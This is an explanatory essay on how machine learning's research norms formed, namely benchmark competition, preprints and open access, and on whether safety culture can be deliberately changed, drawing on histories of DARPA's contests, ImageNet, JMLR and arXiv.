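# How researcher norms in machine learning formed, and whether safety culture can be deliberately changed

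## What a research norm is and what counts as changing one

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by processing data, instead of following rules a person wrote in advance. Its researchers compare methods on shared tests, post papers online before peer review, and often publish the code behind their results. They mostly picked up these distinctive habits from one another, without being ordered to.

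These habits now interest people who worry that AI systems could do serious harm. If a field can come to treat releasing code as normal, it might come to treat careful safety work as normal too, and someone might be able to speed up that change. Other groups have deliberately tried to change their own practices, including psychologists, medical journals, hospitals and biologists who handle dangerous organisms. Whether they succeeded depends largely on what counts as success, so we need some definitions.

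### Norms, habits, beliefs and rules

A norm is a practice that members of a group follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. Whether code sharing, meaning the release of the program that produced a paper's results, is a norm depends on why researchers do it. A researcher who uploads her code with every paper because she thinks science should be open, and who would continue even if no one else did, is acting on a private belief. If she does it because she always has, it is a habit. If a conference would otherwise reject her paper, she is obeying a written rule with a formal penalty. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the field's main conferences, has such rules. For example, authors who declare false conflicts of interest to influence who reviews them risk rejection without review. The researcher is following a norm only if she shares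 her code partly because her colleagues share theirs and would think less of her if she did not.

An observer who only sees the upload cannot tell these cases apart. They differ in what happens when circumstances change, and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, bases her definition of a social norm on that difference. A rule is a social norm in a population, for some type of situation, if enough of the population knows that the rule applies there and prefers to follow it on condition that they hold certain expectations. They must believe that enough others follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think that they, too, ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that those others might punish or reward them. People who lose these expectations no longer prefer to follow the rule.

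Under this definition, a norm can exist even when hardly anyone follows it. For example, almost no one in a field might release their code, even though many would if they saw enough others doing so. How many others is enough varies from person to person. Conversely, everyone may conform to a practice that most privately dislike, because each person sees the others conforming and assumes they believe in it.

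Bicchieri's model case is the prisoner's dilemma, and her payoffs can be applied to code sharing. Two laboratories each decide whether to release their code. If both do, each gains 3. If only one does, it gets 0, and the laboratory that held back gets 4 because it has its rival's code and keeps its own head start. If neither does, each gets 1. A laboratory that cares only about these payoffs will hold back whatever its rival does, because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so two such laboratories both end up with 1. A laboratory that follows a norm of sharing ranks mutual release first, mutual secrecy second, holding back while the other releases third, and releasing alone last. Its best move therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If both laboratories follow the norm, mutual release and mutual secrecy are both stable.

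Established practices are hard to dislodge, whether or not they are good ones. Baronchelli (2024) explains in *Shaping new norms for AI* that once a norm is in place, it is in everyone's interest to comply. To change a norm, a group may have to reach a tipping point, the share of people following a new practice above which the rest find it worthwhile to join.

Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, named four norms of science. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of who made it. "Communism", in the sense of common ownership, makes findings the property of the community and leaves the discoverer only recognition. Disinterestedness depends less on good character than on supervision, since scientists answer to expert colleagues who can check their work. Organized skepticism means suspending judgment until the evidence and logic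 have been examined. Merton thought that scientists learn these norms by precept and example, that sanctions reinforce them, and that individuals absorb them to varying degrees as a conscience. He inferred them partly from the indignation scientists show when somebody breaks them, which is still a useful test. If a paper appears without code and nobody minds, code sharing is probably not yet a norm in that part of the field. Critics later responded to Merton by describing "counternorms" that push scientists toward the opposite behavior.

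### How machine learning research reaches the public

Conference papers matter most in machine learning, whereas in many other sciences journal articles do. The most important conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three large annual meetings. The field also has journals, but NeurIPS (2026) is presenting 88 papers that journals had already accepted at its 2026 meeting to give them more visibility, which suggests that researchers pay more attention to conferences.

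Conferences choose papers by peer review. About three reviewers read each submission in full and score it, and an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, helps decide whether to accept it. In 2025, NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions and used 21,921 technical reviewers, roughly one per submission (NeurIPS, 2025). The next year it received 30,709 submissions. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, estimate that reviewing them took 184,000 hours, at two hours per review. Which papers are accepted is still partly luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of papers to two independent committees, and both times the second committee rejected about half the papers the first had accepted.

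Researchers want their papers accepted, so a conference can attach conditions to acceptance. Such a condition is a mandate, which is a practice that a journal, conference, funder or law requires in return for something researchers want. It is often a checklist on which authors state whether they have taken certain steps. Conferences are what Baronchelli calls informal institutions. They can set terms for participants but cannot stop anyone from publishing elsewhere. He warns that such institutions copy one another, so a standard may spread because a prestigious body adopted it early, whatever its merits. Compliance may also go unchecked, since reviewers with two hours for a paper are unlikely to spend much of that time checking whether the code runs.

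Much of the field shares work before peer review, partly for speed. Researchers post these papers, called preprints, usually on arXiv, a server where volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the strains of the conference system, argues that a yearly cycle cannot keep up with how quickly AI research now goes out of date. To judge quickly whether a new method is any good, readers look at its results on benchmarks, which have become the field's standard measure. A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and score for comparing methods.

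The cost of talent and energy has concentrated cutting-edge work in a few private firms, as Baronchelli observes. According to *Rejoinder* (2026), a statistical paper on peer review, much of the research from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek appears in reports whose release cannot be delayed for peer review. Conference rules therefore have less influence on companies than on universities. A new mandate immediately affects a doctoral student who needs an acceptance, but a company can ignore it for work it publishes on its own website. Company researchers also submit to conferences, so the rules still apply to some of their work.

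### Safety culture and safety climate

The phrase "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The phrase came into wide use before people agreed on its meaning. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Safety issues were to have overriding priority, ahead of production and project schedules if necessary.

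The group divided safety culture into a framework that managers set up (policy, clear responsibilities, resources, training, audits) and the way staff respond to it. It thought good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. It also expected every organization to respond to this description with "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions for self-examination, which it said were not meant as a yes/no checklist.

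The 1991 definition is awkward because if safety culture exists only where safety gets the attention it deserves, nobody can have a bad one. The term is more useful if it covers the shared priorities and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organization's or field's daily work. Every laboratory then has a safety culture, and some have a poor one. Safety culture includes norms. For example, whether a junior engineer can delay a launch to run one more test without colleagues treating her as a nuisance depends on norms as much as on policy.

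Culture in this sense is slow to observe because someone has to watch how people work. Researchers can instead use questionnaires to measure safety climate, which is how seriously staff say their workplace takes safety. This is quicker, but it gives only a snapshot and is an imperfect measure of the underlying culture. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) found statistical links between climate scores and workers' safety behavior, but concluded that the path from climate to behavior to accidents was less clear-cut than commonly assumed, so a better score doesn't by itself show that workers are safer.

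### Four levels of change

An attempt to change a culture can succeed or fail at four levels. Stated attitude is what people say they favor, such as sharing code. Formal compliance is what they put on a form, such as a ticked box or a link to a repository. Actual practice is what they do, such as putting the complete program in that repository. The final result is whether the reform achieved its purpose, which for code sharing might be to let other people rerun the analysis and catch its errors.

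Success at one level need not carry over to the next, and data sharing shows how large the gap can be. Thibault, Amaral and colleagues (2023), in *Open Science 2.0*, an essay that draws mostly on biomedicine and psychology, cite a meta-analysis of more than two million publications. Between 5 and 11 percent of the papers declared that their data were public. Only 1 to 3 percent actually had public data. On the midpoints of those ranges, about three declarations in four had nothing behind them. Over time, moreover, only the declarations became more common. Anyone who tracked the campaign for open data by counting statements in papers would have seen steady progress, and anyone who went looking for the data would have seen none. Even where the data are available, Thibault and colleagues point to evidence from psychology that other researchers often cannot readily find or reuse them. (For code,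 the estimate was under half a percent.)

Bicchieri's definition suggests that whether a change outlasts the pressure behind it depends on why people complied. People who conform only to avoid punishment will stop when the conference stops checking. Those who accept that their colleagues are right to expect compliance may continue, provided they see their colleagues continuing too. The two groups behave alike while the mandate is in force, so a study that ends before the mandate does cannot show how many people are in each.

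### What each kind of evidence can establish

Historical records and case histories show the order of events and the motives people gave. For example, Thibault and colleagues describe volunteers' nearly decade-long campaign to get biologists to identify antibodies and other research materials by a standard code. Changing journals' instructions to authors did little, and discussion of the codes shifted when prominent journals such as *Cell* began visibly asking for them. Prestige is a plausible explanation, but the history cannot show what would have happened if *Cell* had not asked.

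Counts of papers show behavior. In the antibody case, the share of references with enough detail to trace the product rose from 15 percent in the 1990s to nearly half in 2020. Practice changed, but the count doesn't show whether authors cared, obeyed a rule, or copied the last paper they had read. A count's value also depends on what is counted, as the data declarations show.

Surveys record what people say they believe and, if the questions are good, what they expect of others, but not what people actually do. Stated beliefs and expectations of others can differ a lot. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which all the landlords in an Oregon group said they would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would.

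Researchers use models to work out what would follow from a set of assumptions. Arbuzov and colleagues, for example, simulated a new way of reviewing conference papers and found that it would select better papers in fewer hours. They had no measurements of how accurately people would make some of the new judgments, so they assumed the accuracy of an ordinary review and tested how much the result depended on that assumption. Such a model can show that a proposal is worth trying, but not that it works.

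Randomized trials provide the best evidence of cause. Researchers randomly assign people or papers to receive a treatment, such as a reminder to share data, or to go without it. With enough cases, chance alone is unlikely to explain a large difference between the groups. But a norm depends on what people expect of one another, and a trial usually treats some individuals and leaves the rest of the field unchanged. It could therefore miss an effect that appears only when most people change at once.

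Before-and-after studies can cover a whole field at once, but they leave the cause uncertain. In October 2026 arXiv, overwhelmed by AI-written papers, limited each author to two new submissions a month. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, about double the figure of two years earlier. In October it received 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may have been in force without having its intended result, but submissions were already climbing steeply and might have climbed further without it, and one month is very little evidence. The cap was also meant to stop a few prolific authors from using up the moderators' time, which the total doesn't measure.

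Reformers often change several things at once, which makes it harder to tell what each change did. When the ALMA observatory began having applicants for telescope time rank one another's proposals, it also made the review anonymous on both sides. As Arbuzov and colleagues note, nobody can now separate the effects of the two changes.

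## How competition on benchmarks became the standard of progress

Around 1960, several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting. Each tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell which method worked best. At Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky built a scanner that recorded handwritten characters on punch cards. They had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, 1,800 characters in all. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman offered to mail a set to anyone who paid for copying and postage. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) begins its history of benchmarking with these cards.

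Tests on the cards cast doubt on some claims. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4 percent accuracy for their method, but Highleyman and Kamentsky got 19.6 percent when they reran it on their own data. When Bledsoe tried the cards himself, he trained the program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first recorded split between training data and test data. The split matters because a program can do well on examples it has already seen just by memorizing them.

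Highleyman called his data incomplete and temporary, and thought a formal standard would need much more planning. Nobody required researchers to use the cards, and the habit faded. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, writes in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that they "hibernated throughout the 1970s". A convenient shared test was apparently not enough to create a lasting norm.

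### Money without tests

DARPA, the US defense department's research agency, provided much of the money for early AI and asked for little proof of progress. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs the period from archives and 45 interviews. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's first computing programs, believed in funding people instead of projects. DARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and for the next three decades it gave grants of two or three million dollars a year to leading figures at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The same people met with agency staff to help plan what DARPA would fund next.

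DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the AI research they funded. Grantees had an understanding not to embarrass one another, so managers watched how nervous a speaker looked and how the other grantees reacted, according to a history the agency commissioned. Researchers demonstrated their programs on puzzles and other small problems. Rival schools disagreed about what intelligence was, so no result could settle an argument between them. Some insiders wanted better evaluation, including John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who pleaded for more rigor in a 1984 presidential address to the field's main association.

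By then companies were investing heavily in expert systems, programs that reasoned from if-then rules supplied by human specialists. Engineers had to enter every rule by hand, and a missing one could produce absurd errors. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system. In the late 1980s the boom collapsed, start-ups closed and the unconditional grants ended. Speech recognition had been out of favor for longer. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, said it attracted funders the way schemes for turning water into gasoline did. Apart from one program in the early 1970s, funders mostly avoided the field until the mid-1980s.

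### The speech recognition contest

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager with a small budget, proposed funding speech recognition through a competition that would immediately show what the agency's money had bought. Another manager, Charles Wayne, organized the first competition in 1987. People later called this approach the common task framework.

DARPA chose a narrow task, transcribing recorded speech. Teams trained their systems on shared recordings that came with correct transcripts. The organizers then tested the systems on recordings they had kept hidden, so memorizing the training examples didn't help. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body with no stake in who won, prepared the tests. Each system received a single score, the share of words it got right. The winner got the grant, but every team had to explain its method to the others. This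 requirement kept laboratories from using their rivals' work while hiding their own, which was the temptation in the code-sharing dilemma. It also let everyone start the next round from the best method so far.

The first contest had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon's system relied on rules written by people. The other system, from the company BBN Technologies, used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unobserved states, such as parts of sounds, that each produce acoustic signals with certain probabilities. The program estimates those probabilities from recordings, then looks for the words most likely to have produced a new recording. According to John Makhoul, who helped build the system, theory-minded linguists had dismissed this approach as "dumb engineering". To everyone's surprise, BBN's system narrowly won. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical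 approach won decisively.

People knew word accuracy was a crude measure, since it counted missing "not" the same as missing "the". But using it had settled a dispute after years of argument had failed to.

### Why researchers went along

Many researchers disliked the contests at first, and one complained that it was "like being in first grade again". They took part mainly because they needed the funding. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that, in the United States at least, funders of that period would not have paid for any other kind of program. Kenneth Church, who worked in computational linguistics during the change, remembers reviewers there marking up papers from their own school and marking down the rest. A good score gave authors evidence they could show to reviewers from another school.

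Researchers also found scores useful in their daily work. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the data behind machine learning, quotes Church's recollection that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) recounts how Mark Liberman, a linguist who worked in the field at the time, compares the cycle of adjusting a system and rescoring it to an addictive gambling game. According to Orr and Kang, some laboratories joined the contests without any DARPA funding, so a penalty can't explain why they took part.

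The shared tasks were also easy to join. A newcomer needed the data and a program, and didn't have to take sides on the nature of intelligence or have studied with a researcher DARPA favored. *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) credits the shared tasks with creating research communities that crossed organizations and national borders.

### From speech to the rest of the field

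The practice soon spread beyond DARPA's contests. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Pat Langley, who edited the field's first journal, recalled that researchers quickly adopted this UCI repository because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. In the 1990s, researchers assembled MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and, in its usual version, 10,000 for testing. One of them, Yann LeCun, kept an informal league table on his website. In February 1999 it ran from a simple linear method with 12 percent errors to a neural network with 0.7 percent. (A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights until its outputs match the examples.)

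Expectations changed along with the tools. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. NeurIPS stayed mostly theoretical for longer. Koch and Peterson write that a record benchmark score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main machine learning venues. By then, benchmarking fit the definition of a norm well, since researchers reported scores partly because they expected reviewers to look for them.

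Companies then took over as sponsors. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own. It released about 100 million ratings and kept another three million secret, half to run a public leaderboard and half to decide the winner. *Datasets* counts 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. Orr and Kang's figure of about 40,000 teams presumably includes those that signed up but never submitted anything.

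Netflix never used the winning entry of 2009, which combined 104 algorithms, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. The company had also begun streaming films, so it could observe what people watched and had less need to predict their ratings. Still, researchers learned from the contest how useful matrix factorization was. This technique fills in missing ratings by describing each customer and film with a few hidden traits. Others had proposed it for films in 1998, but until the contest it wasn't clear that it beat the older methods.

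ImageNet had the largest effect. From 2010 to 2017, its organizers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every rival by more than ten percentage points. Its design closely resembled one of LeCun's from 1989, but its makers trained it on graphics chips, which let them use 60 million weights. Koch and Peterson examined 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues and found that the number of publications on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, began to rise sharply in 2013. The number on other methods stayed flat while the field grew.

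### What the scores pushed aside

Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots a method's accuracy against the number of training examples. If two methods both reach 95 percent accuracy, a table of final scores makes them look equal, but their learning curves may show that one needed only a tenth as much data as the other. Such tables have largely replaced learning curves, so researchers have less reason to work on methods that learn from little data.

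Theoretical guarantees also lost influence. In 1984 Leslie Valiant had proposed that a good learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, have an error rate of at most ε. The number of examples and the computing time it needs may grow only moderately (polynomially) as ε and δ shrink. Unlike a table of accuracy scores, this standard rules out methods that are accurate but hopelessly slow. Large neural networks had no comparable guarantees. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award at NeurIPS in 2017, they compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied that neglecting effective methods because nobody yet understands them is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

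In 1993, Church helped start the workshops that brought data-driven methods back into computational linguistics, so he is criticizing the field as an insider. He and Hestness think the field is better off with evaluation than without it, but they worry that "mindless metrics" have replaced empty debates and that authors no longer feel obliged to explain why a method works.

Koch and Peterson credit benchmarks with much of AI's rapid progress, which they say came largely because the field let outsiders set its goals. They also blame benchmarks for what they call a monoculture. If publication depends on beating the best score, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best system. After 2012 that usually meant a larger neural network, with more data and electricity. Few universities could afford this, so companies gained control of the research agenda.

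The charge that benchmarks narrowed the field is only partly convincing. For about 25 years after the first speech contest, benchmarks coexisted with a wide range of methods, including decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models, each popular for a time. Competition on scores therefore didn't narrow the field by itself. Koch and Peterson also give large roles to graphics chips, huge datasets and corporate money, and their history can't separate the effects of these from the effect of benchmarks. Good benchmark results also won acceptance for unfashionable ideas in 1987 and 2012. Benchmarks probably narrow a field most when one approach keeps winning for whoever spends the most on it.

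### Why did it work?

Statisticians had reason to expect benchmarks to fail. A standard textbook advises keeping the test data in a "vault" until the end, because anyone who tests many models and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck. For example, if a model's true accuracy is 90 percent, its score on 10,000 test images will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. If researchers test a thousand equally good models whose errors are independent, the highest score will be about one point too high, and a one-point lead would count as progress on many leaderboards. The error grows when people use each score to design the next model, since they gradually fit their designs to the quirks of that test.

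Machine learning researchers ignored the advice. They put their test sets online and ran tens of thousands of evaluations on popular ones. To measure the effect of this reuse, Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then tested a large collection of older and newer models. All the models did worse on the new tests, and the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. Yet the models' ranking hardly changed, even though the newer models' designers had had the most opportunity to fit the old test. *Datasets* attributes the drop mainly to slight differences between the old and new images.

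*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. A model's accuracy score, such as 95 percent, holds only for one set of images, but the finding that it beats another model usually carries over to other sets. In a further test that Hardt cites, researchers retrained the main ImageNet designs on a deliberately different and messier collection of pictures, and the ranking stayed the same. Hardt thinks the field got away with the practice "mostly by sheer luck", and he tries to supply the missing theory.

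### Did DARPA create the norm on purpose?

This history is some evidence, though not proof, that a funder can design a norm. Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, says that DARPA invented the common task as a new way to organize and manage research. The order of events fits, since speech researchers objected first, complied for the money and only later embraced the practice.

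But many of the witnesses took part in the events they describe. Wayne co-wrote one of the standard accounts with Liberman, and Koch and Peterson interviewed the officials who had introduced the tests. Participants may well remember their own role as more decisive than it was. The histories also disagree about whose idea the tests were. Koch and Peterson credit Sears in 1985, while Orr and Kang credit Wayne in 1986.

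Measured comparison was also spreading in fields where DARPA had little involvement. Document search researchers had used shared tests since the 1960s. So had computer buyers, as Campolo notes, and in 1988 the industry group SPEC set up common tests for hardware. Aha's repository was a student's initiative. Machine learning might have adopted benchmarks without DARPA, perhaps later, but there is no way to know.

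Sears's proposal was also narrower than its eventual effect. He wanted to measure what DARPA got for its money in speech recognition, and the agency deliberately created a mandate only for its own grantees. The mandate grew into a norm for the whole field because researchers found scores useful and reviewers came to expect them.

Several conditions helped benchmark competition take hold in speech recognition. Researchers had few sources of money besides DARPA. Campolo, drawing on the historian Theodore Porter, observes that outsiders tend to impose numerical standards on weak and distrusted groups, as when political pressure pushed US Army engineers into cost-benefit analysis. Speech recognition also suited benchmark scoring, since anyone could easily check a transcribed word and few would dispute the answer. DARPA also kept up its support, and a summary of Liberman and Wayne's account from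 AAAI, the field's main American association, lists strong multiyear funding among the reasons for success.

A government agency would find this hard to repeat in AI today. Koch and Peterson report that in 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta alone spent at least $20 billion. Church, who had directed language research at the Chinese company Baidu, told them that "NIST no longer matters".

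### Worn-out tests and unwilling subjects

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best systems once they approach a perfect score, and researchers then build a harder one. Language models have added another problem because companies train them on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the test questions. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student outscores a stronger one by having prepared better. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that in February 2026 OpenAI declared this benchmark, a widely used set of real software problems, to be of no further value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

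Hardt suggests giving every model the same practice material before comparing them. Other researchers have proposed benchmarks that collect harder questions as models improve. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that progress on these can stall after a few rounds. When a test combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few poor models can change the order at the top.

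The practice has spread to other sciences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the 2024 Nobel Prize that John Jumper shared for predicting protein structures as the first awarded for benchmark-driven research. Some mathematicians have organized to resist the practice in their field. On September 11, 2026, a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*).

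The medalists accept that AI can now solve important problems, but they object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. A Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), sets out their reasoning. Mathematicians value a famous problem because solving it has usually required a new idea, which others then explain in talks, simplify and eventually teach to students. The solution is a proxy for understanding. If companies race to produce solutions, the number of solutions can grow without mathematicians understanding more. The medalists also say that some companies rushed to announce results without extracting the new ideas or citing earlier work.

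Merton's test of a norm is whether people become indignant when someone breaks it, and it applies well here. Um Sang-il, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told 정 (*수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, 2026) that mathematicians traditionally don't rush, but develop a result further and then lecture on it so that everyone benefits. He found little of this in the announcements about AI. Within a week the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

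Not everyone agreed. Tim Gowers, himself a Fields medalist, explained on his blog why he hadn't signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a proof, have changed before. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, too much for one person to absorb fully, so mathematicians interpret them collectively. He expects them to learn to interpret AI's work the same way.

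The mathematicians have less leverage than the speech researchers of 1987 had. DARPA needed researchers to enter its contest, and it offered them money and a score they came to find useful. An AI company can test its models on open problems without mathematicians' cooperation, so their disapproval will change the company's behavior only if the company cares what they think.

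## How rapid preprints and shared code became normal

On October 8, 2001, forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, then the field's leading journal, announced in a public letter that they had resigned. A university library paid $1,050 a year for the journal, though researchers wrote and reviewed its papers without pay. Authors could wait up to a year for publication in print.

*Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan, 2001) was signed by researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argued that researchers had needed a publisher to circulate their papers fifteen years earlier, but that papers now spread easily over the internet and subscriptions mainly kept readers out. Authors received none of the revenue. The signatories urged colleagues to submit to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which was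 free to read and let authors keep their copyright. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, had started the journal in 2000.

The old journal's editor and its publisher, Kluwer, disputed the charge that it restricted access. Holte (2001), in *Response to Machine Learning journal board resignation*, wrote that within the past year the journal had begun letting authors post papers on their own websites, and that Kluwer offered each accepted paper free online until it appeared in print. Kluwer (2001) added that the journal's revenue helped it start new journals. A Boston Globe article from November 2001, reproduced in JMLR's own history, says that Kluwer changed its policy on personal websites only after the resignations. By either account, Kluwer changed its policy once a free rival existed, so competition may have mattered as much as protest.

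Holte told the Globe that no journal could be the flagship without a track record, however famous its editors. Tenure committees knew what a paper in *Machine Learning* was worth, and a young researcher who published in an unknown free journal took a risk. The joint resignation reduced that risk. Gavaghan, in *The future's bright, the future's online*, described it as a powerful message to those committees that JMLR had serious backing. About two-thirds of the board left together and took much of the prestige with them, whereas one editor resigning alone would have given up a prestigious post and changed little. In the 2002 citation rankings, JMLR came first among 74 AI journals.

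The Journal of Machine Learning Research was also cheap to run. When Yann LeCun praised it as free to both readers and authors, a journal publisher replied that someone must be paying for its staff and servers, and that LeCun seemed to believe in fairies. Shieber, who sold the print edition, then added up the costs in *An efficient journal* (2012) and got about $6.50 per article. The editors were volunteers, MIT lent the web server, and the largest expense was a tax accountant. Shieber didn't expect every field to manage this, since computer scientists can write their own reviewing software and already typeset their own papers.

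Lawrence (2015), in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, recalls that he asked Springer in 2006 to publish the papers from a small workshop and got a dismissive reply quoting a prohibitive price. He turned to JMLR, which launched a free series for workshop and conference papers in early 2007.

By the following decade, many researchers treated free access as something colleagues owed one another. When the publisher of *Nature* planned a subscription journal on machine intelligence, JMLR editors drafted a statement against it in December 2017. AI News (2018) reported that thousands of researchers pledged not to submit to the journal. Their indignation meets Merton's test of a norm, though the journal still launched in 2019.

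### From physics to machine learning

Free journals removed subscription fees, but readers still had to wait for peer review. Physicists were already sharing papers before review. In the 1980s, physicists at major institutes mailed copies of new manuscripts to friends elsewhere, and students waited to get the copies their professors threw out. In an interview for CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalls that string theorists grew impatient and began emailing papers to each other. In the summer of 1991, someone at a physics center in Aspen suggested automating the emails, and Paul Ginsparg had written the programs by the next day.

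Computer scientists got their own section of arXiv in 1998 but mostly ignored it for a decade, because they preferred to post papers on their personal websites. Sutton and Gong (2017) searched arXiv for 82,427 papers from 63 leading computing conferences and found that the share posted there rose from 1 percent in 2007 to 23 percent in 2017. They counted a match only if the titles were identical and the author lists shared a name, and they estimated that this method found 94 percent of true matches.

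Use of arXiv varied widely around this average. At ICML the figure for 2017 was 65 percent, and 48 percent of its papers were online before the conference decided whether to accept them. In some other areas of computing almost nobody used arXiv. Conferences within an area differed much less than the areas did, as one would expect if researchers copied the people whose work they read. But areas also differ in how quickly results go out of date, which could produce the same pattern.

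Machine learning conferences did little to make preprints normal. NeurIPS and ICML allowed them but did not require them. Authors posted preprints because a rejected paper had to wait months for the next deadline and might go through several rounds of submission. Sutton and Gong write that by 2017 nobody could keep up with deep learning without following arXiv. Sometimes an influential paper and the work that built on it appeared in the same conference session.

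When ICLR began in 2013, it adopted LeCun's 2009 proposal to make all submissions and reviews public. Submissions grew from 67 in 2013 to 647 in 2017. Open review clearly did not deter authors, but the growth doesn't show that it attracted them, because deep learning, the conference's main subject, was booming at the same time.

### Preprints and anonymous review

Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers so that a famous name or university doesn't sway them. A preprint shows those names, and arXiv sends alerts about new papers to people who may be reviewing them.

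In 2017 conferences disagreed about whether authors should post preprints during review. AAAI and SIGIR, a conference on document search, discouraged it. No accepted SIGIR paper had been posted early, but 82 of AAAI's 661 had, and Sutton and Gong think many of those authors didn't know about the request. ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, required authors to declare their preprints and rejected papers without review if they didn't. A programming languages conference allowed preprints if authors posted them well before the deadline, so that reviewers wouldn't get a burst of alerts just as they started work.

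Some evidence supports the worry that preprints undermine anonymous review. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2025) cites a survey in which more than a third of reviewers at two leading computer science conferences admitted searching online for papers they were reviewing. It also cites a study which found that less confident reviewers were more likely to give high scores to papers by well-known authors. However, research at three programming and software conferences found that most reviewers could not guess who had written a paper, though preprints were less common there. Preprints also help some of the people anonymity protects, such as researchers at little-known universities, who can read new work immediately and get noticed without waiting for a conference.

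ACL later tried a stricter rule that barred authors from posting or publicizing a paper for a period before submission, but then dropped it. One researcher told Zhou and colleagues that his group used to wait for acceptance before posting, but that authors could post at any time now that the rule was gone. ICLR compromised in 2018, when it began hiding authors' names from reviewers but kept the reviews public.

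### Why researchers say they post early

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 people for about an hour each. Eight worked on AI, four on human-computer interaction and three on both. Eight were students, one was a software engineer, and the rest were postdocs or professors. Five posted all their papers as preprints and two had never posted any. Two members of the research team read the transcripts and grouped the answers by theme.

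Thirteen interviewees mentioned visibility. Conferences release so many papers at once that individual papers are easily overlooked, and a preprint can gain readers and citations beforehand. Thirteen also mentioned the pace of the field, and some of them feared that someone else would publish their idea first. One had seen two very similar papers appear on arXiv two days apart. Another called arXiv "kind of like an insurance", because authors who need something to cite will cite whatever is available.

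Unreliable reviewing was another common reason. Eleven complained that reviews were poor or too strict, and seven that they took too long. One professor's paper spent two years in review before being rejected. Some also posted to help their careers, since an employer can read a preprint but not a paper still under review.

Nine interviewees described preprinting as a norm. One doctoral student picked it up from her adviser without ever discussing it. Another interviewee's former adviser, who worked in biotechnology, had forbidden her to post her master's thesis as a preprint, partly because that field did not accept the practice.

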